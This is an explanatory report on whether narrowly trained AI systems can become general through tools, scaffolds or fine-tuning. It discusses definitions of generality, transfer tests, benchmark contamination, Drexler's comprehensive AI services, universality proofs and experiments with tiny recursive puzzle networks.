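# Whether narrowly trained AI systems can become general through tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning

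## What it would mean for a narrow system to become general

A narrow AI system is one whose training data come from a single kind of task, such as one board game or one format of puzzle. A general system handles many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody prepared it for. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champions at Go, is narrow because it only plays Go. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are far more general, since the same model can write code, translate a letter and work through a mathematics problem. Their developers train them from the start on an enormous range of text, at great expense. A narrow system might instead become general later, if someone connects it to other programs, wraps it in software that organises its work, or trains it a little further.

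Answers to this question tend to conflate the claim that tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning can bring out breadth a model already has with the claim that they can create breadth where there was none. If a scaffold makes a language model more useful at fifty jobs, that supports the first claim, but it may have no bearing on what the same scaffold would do for a Go program.

### How developers build a model and add to it

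The first and largest stage in building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. For example, training adjusts the model until "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of "The capital of France is". Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion such pieces, according to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The task is simple and always the same, but the data are broad, and this report judges whether a system is narrow by its training data.

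Developers then usually fine-tune the resulting base model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply worked answers, such as a written solution to a word problem, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score the model's attempts, not worked answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct final answer a score of 1 and anything else a 0. One of its problems asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. The correct answer is 7, so when the model writes a batch of attempts, those with 7 as their final answer earn the reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

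Tools and scaffolds do not change the model itself. Tool use means the model calls an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, describes an example in its test report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faced with an unfamiliar maze game, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote a small maze-solving program and ran it. A scaffold, which ARC Prize and many others call a harness, is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. A very simple scaffold carries forward the notes the model selects from one move to the next. A more elaborate one might have one model draft a plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them.

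Aschenbrenner calls the gains from such changes "unhobbling", by which he means "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default" so that they can use abilities they already have. He compares an early language model to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. A scratchpad would improve that person's answers without teaching them any new mathematics. He reports that GPT-4 on its own solved about 2% of the real software-engineering tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark, and 14 to 23% inside the scaffold of the coding agent Devin. Such gains are one of the three trends behind his forecast that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

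The word "unhobbling" assumes that the model already has an ability to release. GPT-4 had seen a great deal of code in pretraining before anyone put a scaffold around it, but there is no reason to think that a Go network has a latent ability to engineer software. Some items on Aschenbrenner's list of unhobblings also fit the definition better than others. Step-by-step reasoning fits it well, but a web browser gives the model facts it never had, which is closer to adding something than to removing a hobble.

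### Three meanings of generality

In one common usage, a system is general if it does many tasks well. The Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, similarly defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). The framework rates performance separately, so a system can be both superb and narrow. AlphaGo, for example, is classified as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where virtuoso means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework makes generality all or nothing. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five degrees instead. Degrees suit the present question better,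 because tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning could plausibly widen a system's range somewhat without making it general in any strong sense.

In a stricter usage, a general system must be competent at tasks it was not prepared for. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites a paraphrase of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, on which AI is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Preparation here includes whatever the developer knew. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author had studied the puzzles and written the solution into the code, so the test in effect measured the author's ability. Chollet therefore wants tests of "developer-aware" generalisation, which use situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. He also argues that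 adding more tasks to a test does not help much, since developers can read the list and practise for it. On this view, a system is narrow in practice if, when the task shifts slightly, some human reprogramming or reconfiguration is generally necessary, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) puts it.

The third meaning concerns learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This goes back to Chollet's formal definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. Skill alone can mislead because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out, developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises. On this account, if one chess program needed a million games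 to reach the strength another reached in fifty, the two would differ greatly in intelligence.

A system can be general in one of these senses but not in another. A thousand narrow programs behind a switchboard that sends each request to the right one would do many tasks well, but would fail on any request that none of them covers. A model that developers can fine-tune to do almost anything, provided they supply half a million examples each time, could acquire many skills while learning each of them very inefficiently.

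A workable standard, combining the first two meanings, is competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including ones the system was not prepared for. This standard is scaled to human abilities. Chollet calls generality in this sense "general" only in a limited way, and some critics hold that human intelligence is itself specialised. Learning efficiency is arguably the deeper idea, but it is hard to measure because one has to know what a system had already seen, and developers of most recent models do not publish their pretraining data.

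### Starting points and additions

Whether an addition makes a system general may depend on the system it is added to. This gives four cases, and the table has one example of each. Hex is a board game, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a strong focus on mathematics.

| Starting point | Tools and scaffold | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly trained | A Hex-playing network gets more computing time to think about each move | AlphaGo, having learned to imitate expert games, plays millions of games against itself |
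| Broadly trained | GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar puzzle games in a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B undergoes RL on mathematics problems |

Both examples in the top row come from Situational Awareness, which uses them as analogies for what language models might do next. In Jones's 2021 work on Hex, about 16 times more computation during play made up for roughly 10 times less in training. Self-play took AlphaGo from a good imitation of human experts to superhuman strength at Go. These gains are large, but neither example gives any evidence that the system improved at a second game or at anything other than games.

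Nearly all the published evidence falls in the bottom row, because developers build on language models and researchers study them. Astra's score on the puzzle games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness, but the underlying model had already been broadly pretrained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is specialised, since its developers adapted it to one domain, but it is not narrow, because it had first been pretrained on web-scale text. If a scaffold or a round of fine-tuning improves such a model on ten unrelated tasks, the breadth could have come from the addition or from the pretraining. Finding out would require making the same addition to a narrow system and checking whether the breadth still appeared.

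Tools also make it harder to say what counts as the system. When Astra could run its own code in a sandbox, ARC Prize advised reading the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That seems fair, and it need not count against the model. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that people are not fully general reasoners without tools either, citing seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which is easy to define but very hard to play in one's head. But the combination can also be general simply because one of the tools is. A Go program connected to a chatbot could answer questions about Roman history, but nobody would conclude that the Go program had become general. The test is whether the narrow system contributes to the new tasks, for instance by choosing the right tool or interpreting its output.

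### The transfer test

An addition produces generality only if it improves performance on tasks it did not target. If developers fine-tune a model on algebra, for example, an improvement in algebra alone does not meet this test. The model must also get better at other tasks, such as planning journeys or reading contracts, which is called transfer.

Untargeted tasks need to be chosen with care. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience on business tasks, has 24 groups of five training tasks and five held-out test tasks, with the rules needed for the test tasks spread across the training tasks. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure outright, an improvement may be the reuse of a template. It also warns that if the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent is unable to learn,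 since it had nothing relevant to learn from. This second warning matters less when the question is generality, because failure on unrelated tasks does show that this particular addition did not make the system general, even if the system could perhaps learn those tasks some other way.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because an addition can also raise scores on untargeted tasks by releasing abilities the model already had. Checking for this requires careful measurement of what the base model could do beforehand. Wu and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, climbs steeply under RL. The base model scored much higher when they retested it without the formatting that presents each question as a chat message. Most of the apparent gain from RL was therefore a return to a score the model could already reach.

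### Model size and hidden overlap

Size is the first of two things that can make the transfer test give the wrong answer. Larger models with more training do better at most things, so if a big, broadly trained model beats a small narrow one, the breadth of its data may not be the reason. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores tracked pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Size isn't the only factor, though, because ARC Prize's analysis of its 2025 competition describes networks that are extremely small for the scores they reach, which were trained directly to represent a program that solves a puzzle. A fair comparison holds size and compute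 equal, or keeps one model fixed and changes only what is added to it.

The second confound is hidden overlap between what a model trained on and what the test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a subtle form of it once they had allowed for compute. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c<sub>e</sub> is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is thus the advantage of being new at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Then they fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same task data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions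 from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Newer models had apparently been ahead mainly because their developers had already trained them on tasks of that type.

They also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning a copy of each older model on the task data. The copies outperformed the originals by a margin similar to that of the newer models. When they then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies on the task data, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

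Some older models that had been guessing on MMLU made double-digit gains after fine-tuning on questions from other tests. They are more likely to have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, a single skill that helps in every subject tested in that format, than to have improved broadly. The gains might still look like the broad improvement that the transfer test requires, because MMLU covers many subjects and the fine-tuning questions came from elsewhere.

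Test problems can also appear verbatim in the training data. Several groups had reported that RL improves Qwen models on MATH-500 even when the rewards are random, which should teach a model nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that the test problems had leaked into pretraining, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a test released later, both models scored 0%. The comparison with Llama matters because some endings are easy to guess. When given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama also completed 17.8% of them exactly.

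They then wrote a generator of fresh arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, rather than Qwen's general strength at mathematics, explains the earlier results. That is probably right, but the new test also changed the kind of mathematics, from competition problems to long calculations.

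Developers can screen training data for copied test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a screen covers only the training data a developer can access, and most outside researchers can't access the pretraining data. It also looks only for particular problems that recur, and the MMLU result shows that a model can benefit from familiarity with a type of question without having seen any of the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report that predates GPT-6 Astra, extends this concern to reasoning models. It found that their performance was still tied to the knowledge their training covered.

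## Theoretical arguments about where generality comes from

Theory can suggest what a narrow system would need to become general, though it cannot measure how broad a particular model is. One view is that enough narrow systems, with a router that sends each task to the right one, might together do whatever a general system could, so no single system would have to become general.

### Combining narrow services

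In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler develops this view under the name comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is anything an AI system does for a user or another system, such as translating a document or recognising a face. Drexler wrote the report largely to challenge the assumption that advanced AI would take the form of a single agent with its own goals. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

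Drexler's model is the human organisation. A chemical company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, because its chemists, engineers and accountants know different things. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and Drexler expects the same to hold for machines. He cites a 2017 translation system in which one component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts all began with the same design and came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training, without anyone assigning them.

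To explain how such a collection could handle an arbitrary request, Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Services cover this space like tiles on a floor, with broader services as larger tiles. A computer could represent every task and service as a long list of numbers, trained so that a task's numbers are close to those of suitable services. It could then find the right service by searching for the lists closest to the task's. When Drexler wrote, one algorithm could already find 100 close matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

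AI services will not cover every task, and Drexler proposes to fill the gaps with services that develop other services. If no existing service could handle a request, it would go to a system that trains a new one, which would require data, computing power and some delay the first time. Slower, broader systems behind that one would do AI research, searching for new network designs and training methods. Drexler concludes that a well-integrated collection of services that can extend itself in this way is general AI.

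Drexler's account of how to organise broad capability is plausible, but it gives less support than it seems to for the idea that narrowly trained systems can add up to a general one. His services perform narrow tasks, but their training need not be narrow. He says that a translation service could benefit from training on very broad text and from deep knowledge of subjects like psychology, history and engineering. Such a service would resemble a language model restricted to one job.

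The comparison with a company also works best when the parts of a job are nearly independent, and in many jobs they aren't. Someone who negotiates a drug licence needs to know some chemistry, some law, and how each affects the other. Whether AI systems can combine separately learned skills that depend on one another is an empirical question. The company's employees are all general intelligences who have specialised, so they can explain their work to each other and notice when a problem belongs to somebody else.

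Drexler also found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Large language models have made this much easier to imagine. That removes one reason to think composition is the only way to achieve generality, though it doesn't show that composition fails.

### Who covers the missing steps

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the gaps matter. Suppose that tools cover 90% of the types of step in some line of work, that a typical task has 20 steps, which succeed or fail independently, and that a task fails if any step fails. The tools alone would finish 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of tasks. If the system calling the tools can itself handle half of the steps they do not cover, each step succeeds with probability 0.95, and the share of tasks finished rises to 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

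The caller performs only about one step in twenty, but roughly two thirds of the finished tasks include at least one step that no tool could do, so most of the added breadth comes from the caller. If the caller were a Go network, it would presumably handle none of those steps, and the figure would stay at 12%. Even 12% is too high for such a caller, because reaching it requires splitting each task into steps and picking the right tool for each step, which a Go network could not do either.

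Drexler could answer that the calculation holds coverage fixed, whereas his system develops new services on demand. If a service developer filled half the gaps, completion would also reach 36%, without help from the caller. Each new service would remain available, so coverage would keep rising as requests came in.

This is a good answer if the same gaps recur. If the gaps keep changing, the service developer has to keep succeeding at things nobody anticipated, and it would have to fill about 95% of the gaps to finish 90% of the 20-step tasks. A system that could do this would already be competent at tasks it was not prepared for, which is most of what generality means. The breadth would be in the service developer instead of the caller, and one would still have to explain how it got there. In 2019 Drexler expected automated searches for better AI designs to depend on human insight for some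 time, particularly to define the search spaces.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that uncovered steps occur independently. The tools would finish 90% of tasks by themselves if all the uncovered steps fell in the same tenth of tasks, but none if every task contained exactly two uncovered steps. A claim that tools cover 90% of the steps in an occupation is therefore very weak evidence of how much of the occupation they could take over.

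### Generalising from earlier experience

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, attributes generality to how a system learns. Richard Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and distinguishes two ways of achieving it. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training, because it generalises from previous experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to how people harnessed electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to apply separately in each kind of machine.

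The two approaches lead to different expectations about fine-tuning. Suppose developers fine-tune a chess network on Hex and then on draughts. If this is only task-based training, the network may play all three games well but will need just as much training for a fourth. If the network has begun to generalise, it should learn the fourth game faster, or play it passably at once. Only the second outcome would be a step towards generality, and that generality might not extend beyond board games.

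Generalisation matters most where practice is scarce. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games, but no one can run millions of pandemics to train a system to manage the next one, so that system would have to draw on what it had learned elsewhere. Humans show that this is possible, since evolution never selected anyone for calculus or flying aircraft. They are weaker evidence that a narrow system could acquire the ability to generalise late, because a person who learns calculus has already spent years talking, moving around and dealing with other people.

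Ngo's distinction does not specify what kind of experience makes generalisation possible. A program that has played millions of games has a lot of experience, but all of one kind. Broad experience presumably helps because a new task is more likely to resemble something in it. But the broader a system's experience, the harder it is to tell the two approaches apart. Training on web text includes practice at an enormous number of tasks that nobody listed, so a model's apparent generalisation may be the result of task-specific training that its developers did not notice. The newer models' lead in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison was a similar case.

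Drexler and Ngo disagree less than they might appear to about what an advanced system could do. Drexler would count a collection of services as general even if it needed fresh data and a round of training for each new request, as long as it could eventually meet the request. In Ngo's terms, that collection would still be task-based. The difference is how much data and training the system needs for each new task, which recalls Chollet's idea that intelligence is a matter of learning efficiently. This difference matters in practice because some new tasks come with no training data and others are too urgent to wait for training.

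### Universal computation

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. A machine is computationally universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The usual way to prove this is to show that it can imitate every Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. If language models are universal in this sense, they might seem to need only enough time and memory to be fully general.

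*Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proved that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. The proof assumes that the network can store numbers with unlimited precision, which no real computer can do. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studied a more realistic version with limited precision, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's next input, so the text serves as a memory and the model can do more sequential work than a single pass allows. The paper showed that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that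 an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Both results concern what some transformer could do if its parameters had the right values. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) instead connected an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, to an external memory and ran it in a loop. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to its parameters, the model correctly carried out the rules of a small universal Turing machine.

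These proofs answer the objection that transformers could not be general even in principle, at least as far as computation goes, but they do not show that training will find the right weights. A transformer trained only on Go and one trained on the whole web can have the same architecture, so a theorem about the architecture applies equally to both and cannot explain why the second is so much broader. Many settings of the weights would fit the training examples equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and training on Go records does not favor a setting that can also translate French.

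Some functions are easy for a network to represent but very hard for it to learn. A standard example is determining whether certain positions in a long string of zeros and ones contain an even number of ones, when the network isn't told which positions count. A small network with the right weights can compute the answer. But ordinary training tends to fail because a guess that identifies most of the positions, but not all, does no better than chance, so there is no gradual improvement for training to follow.

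Schuurmans's result avoids this problem, since the model he used had already finished training. But in his construction the model acts as a processor, applying one simple rule at a time. Someone would have to supply a program to make the loop useful, and the competence would be in that program. A pocket computer with enough added memory is universal in the same sense, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. A narrow network that could reliably follow a short table of rules could in principle serve as the processor too, without having learned anything about the program's tasks.

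Reliability is also an obstacle for any real model run in a loop. If a model followed each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete a 10,000-step program without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. A scaffold can check for errors and retry, but then the checking has to be reliable.

### The generalist advantage theorem

A more recent argument concerns what training rewards a model for learning. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a model as an encoding that sorts possible situations into groups. The model can distinguish situations in different groups but not those in the same group. Training rewards it for distinguishing two situations only if the difference affects what text comes next.

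Suppose a patient may or may not have a fever and may or may not have a rash, with all four combinations equally likely. One task is to tell whether the patient has a fever, and another is to tell whether the patient has a rash. A specialist in the fever task can answer perfectly by sorting patients into two groups. It can only guess on the rash task, because each group includes patients with and without a rash. A generalist that distinguishes all four combinations can do both tasks.

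The theorem generalises this example. It assumes a finite number of situations, one fixed encoding that the model uses for every task, and an ideal decoder, which always makes the best predictions that the encoding allows. A model's excess loss is the prediction error that remains because its encoding has merged situations it should have kept apart. If a generalist has zero excess loss on an equal mix of tasks, then it has zero excess loss on each of them, so no specialist can beat it. A specialist that has merged two situations w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, when task s requires telling them apart, has an excess loss on that task of at least

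$$(p_1 + p_2)\,D.$$

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the two situations, and D is how far the correct next-word predictions differ between them, averaged over the texts in task s. D is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which weights each situation by its share of the pair's combined probability. Because the task requires telling the two situations apart, D is above zero, and so is the specialist's excess loss. In the medical example, each merged pair has a combined probability of one half and a divergence of one bit, so it contributes half a bit. The two merged pairs add up to one bit, the same as the loss from answering a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin.

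The result is correct but follows almost directly from its assumptions. Excess loss can't be negative, so if its average over several tasks is zero, it must be zero on each. The theorem therefore describes a generalist that has already mastered every task in the mix. It doesn't establish that training on a mix produces such a model, or that a generalist would beat a specialist of the same size. A model too small to distinguish all the necessary situations can't reach zero excess loss. For example, a model that could only sort patients into two groups could not be perfect at both the fever and the rash task, and a specialist would do better on its own task.

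The theorem also doesn't cover learning from a limited amount of data. Dalla Riva separately estimates how many examples would be enough to find a suitable encoding, but calls the estimate "mainly conceptual" unless there are far fewer candidate encodings than in the worst case, where even 20 situations can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. The estimate still assumes the ideal decoder and leaves out the step-by-step process by which real networks learn.

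The ideal decoder is probably the biggest idealisation. On the formal definition, a model distinguishes two situations if its output differs at all between them. Even a network with random weights would probably produce slightly different outputs for almost any two texts, so it would count as distinguishing nearly everything, and the ideal decoder would supply all the competence. In a real model, training has to produce both the distinction and the ability to use it. Dalla Riva calls the shortfall relative to the ideal decoder a decoding gap, and leaves open how large it is for realistic transformers.

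### New distinctions from tools and further training

In the same framework, chain of thought and tools can help a model with fixed weights use the distinctions it already makes. On Dalla Riva's account they do not create new ones, so if the model gives the same output for two situations whatever the prompt, they will not help it tell the two apart. This is a formal version of unhobbling. The argument fits a calculator, which works only on what the model passes to it, better than a search engine, which can give the model new evidence by returning text that describes the difference it missed.

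In this theory, broad training also has a limit, because the simplest encoding that is perfect for the training tasks represents situations identically if those tasks never distinguish them. Dalla Riva trained very small transformers on English, French and German text. They made more errors on Italian and Finnish, and still more on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed more with one another as the text became less familiar. The theory predicts these results, but so would almost any account of learning.

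New data can supply a distinction that a model's training data lacked. In another of Dalla Riva's experiments, small models learned to predict the next character of program code, with brackets left in a varying share of the code. The test was whether a model could predict correctly nested code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The score was essentially zero (−0.002) when training contained no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had them, and 0.78 when all of it did. The models learned the distinction without being told which code was correctly nested, but they learned it from data that contained it, and the test used the same kind of code.

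Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the weights. In the theory, if developers mix new tasks into the original training data, the ideal encoding can gain distinctions without losing any that the old data required. Training on the new tasks alone does not guarantee that those older distinctions survive. If developers make a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, the generalist advantage theorem does not apply, because there is no longer a single encoding, and each copy may keep only what its own task needs. The framework also does not determine whether fine-tuning has created a new distinction or only made an old one easier to use. RL may work largely by shifting a model between strategies it already has.

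## Experiments with systems trained from scratch on one kind of task

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a general method that produces narrow systems. The same learning algorithm produced programs that beat the strongest existing ones at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), starting each time from the rules and random play. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because its inputs and outputs encoded chess pieces and moves.

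DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, using the same weights for each. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks at once, so it didn't need broadening afterwards. The contrast with AlphaZero suggests that breadth depends more on the training data than on the algorithm, but the comparison is far from controlled, because Gato mostly imitated recorded behaviour while AlphaZero learned by playing itself. A better test would be to try to extend a network that has learned one kind of task. Some of the most detailed recent evidence of this sort comes from small networks that solve grid puzzles.

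### A small network that revises its answers

Many of these puzzles come from ARC Prize's benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each task gives two or three example pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder.

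*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a 27-million-parameter network (HRM) for such puzzles, as well as for Sudoku and mazes. Its design, inspired by the brain, has a fast module and a slow one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with one two-layer network of about 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

TRM keeps track of the question x, its current answer y, and a hidden state z, which serves as scratch paper. In each round, the network f first updates the scratch paper six times and then updates the answer once:

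$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \;\text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \;\text{(once)}.$$

The same network does both jobs, and which one it does depends on whether its input includes x. Each improvement step has three rounds, and the model takes up to 16 steps. That makes up to 336 passes through the network, equivalent to passing the question through 672 layers. On a Sudoku, an early draft might have two 7s in the same row, which later steps could correct. Training compares the draft with the correct solution after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has.

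The table gives accuracy in per cent. Only one of the two versions of TRM uses attention, which lets each cell of the grid take information from whichever other cells are relevant.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

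These are impressive results for such small networks. The Sudoku network trained on many shuffled versions of only 1,000 puzzles, then solved most of about 423,000 new ones. On the ARC tasks, TRM did better than several much larger language models from early 2025. However, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that newer language models such as Gemini 3 Pro do much better than every recursive model.

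But each column needed its own training run, as with AlphaZero, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even after training on them. Enlarging the network from two layers to four lowered its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%, with a similar amount of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples because it has too few of them. Larger language models usually do better, but they have far more data to learn from.

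Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the scratch paper into a single state. Some parts of this state change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow parts. The simplified model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, a clear improvement on TRM's published score, equal to about 22 of the 400 tasks. It scored 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, which is half a percentage point above TRM's score, or less than one task out of 120.

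### Puzzle identity

Developers of these networks use every example pair from the ARC tasks as a separate training item, including pairs from the tasks on which they will test the network. They also make up to 1,000 variants of each task, using changes such as rotating the grids or swapping colours. Each variant has an identifier, for which the network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, during training. At test time, the network receives the new grid and the identifier, but not the example pairs. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) describes this embedding as the only channel between the examples and the test grid. Although no two ARC tasks share a rule, success on them is therefore weaker evidence of generality than it would be if the network inferred each rule from the examples at test time.

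The answers to the test grids stay out of the training data, so this is not cheating, but the network has to train on a task before it can attempt it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls this a major limitation of HRM, which works only on puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on the identifiers. A trained copy solved 40% of the tasks, but none when they replaced each identifier with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged. They suggest the embedding may act as a key that retrieves a stored procedure for the task. The fall to zero is not surprising, since a person who saw only the test grid, without the examples, could not know the rule either. The experiment shows where the network stores its information about the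 rule, but not whether it builds that rule from parts it could reuse elsewhere.

A better test is to remove the other puzzles from training, as ARC Prize did with HRM, which had originally trained on examples from 960 tasks. When HRM trained on only the 400 evaluation tasks, its score fell from 41% to 31%. The other 560 tasks had therefore contributed about ten points, and most of the score came from training on the same tasks used in the test.

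Some of the remaining 31% may reflect transfer from one evaluation task to another. CompressARC, a method by Liao and Gu, rules out such transfer by training a separate 76,000-parameter network on each task. It solves 20% of the tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would do about as well if it also trained on each task alone, but did not have time to check. If the guess is right, around half of HRM's score comes from real transfer between tasks, though only within a single puzzle format.

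### Adapting to unseen puzzles

Fine-tuning tests more directly what these networks can carry over to new tasks. The 2025 ARC Prize competition allowed only about a thirty-second of the compute needed to train a TRM from scratch. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) therefore trained a TRM on 1,280 public tasks in advance, then fine-tuned it during the competition on the example pairs of hidden tasks.

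The fine-tuned network scored 6.67% on the hidden tasks after 12,500 training steps, whereas the original training took roughly 750,000. Its earlier training on other puzzles evidently helped, as one would expect if the network had begun to generalise in Ngo's sense, at least among puzzles of this kind.

McGovern also tried fine-tuning the embeddings alone, but this scored close to zero, and updating the whole network worked much better. If the shared network had already learned general operations, such as reflecting a shape or counting objects, a new embedding might have been enough to select the right ones for a new puzzle. The network apparently had to learn something new instead. The evidence is limited because these trials ran for only 6,000 steps and started from a network trained on the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks. More training might have produced useful embeddings.

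Training on a wider range of puzzles in the same format did not clearly help. McGovern trained a second network on an expanded set of puzzles for twice as long, and it scored 4.25% after fine-tuning. A third network, trained even longer but on only 230 hard puzzles, scored 1.27%. The first two networks' scores differ by only about three tasks out of 120, so the difference may well be noise.

### Work outside the puzzle format

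None of this shows that a puzzle network can do anything except puzzles. An ARC network outputs a grid of 900 symbols, each one of ten colours or two special markers. It would need at least new input and output layers to take a question and answer it in words.

The simplified model of Glass and colleagues comes closest to working across formats. They trained one network on six types of pencil puzzle, including Sudoku and a puzzle about placing lamps to light every square. It solved 82% on average across the types, from 50% on Sudoku to 98% on the lamp puzzle. However, it was tested only on these six types, so it is more like a miniature Gato than a narrow system that became broader.

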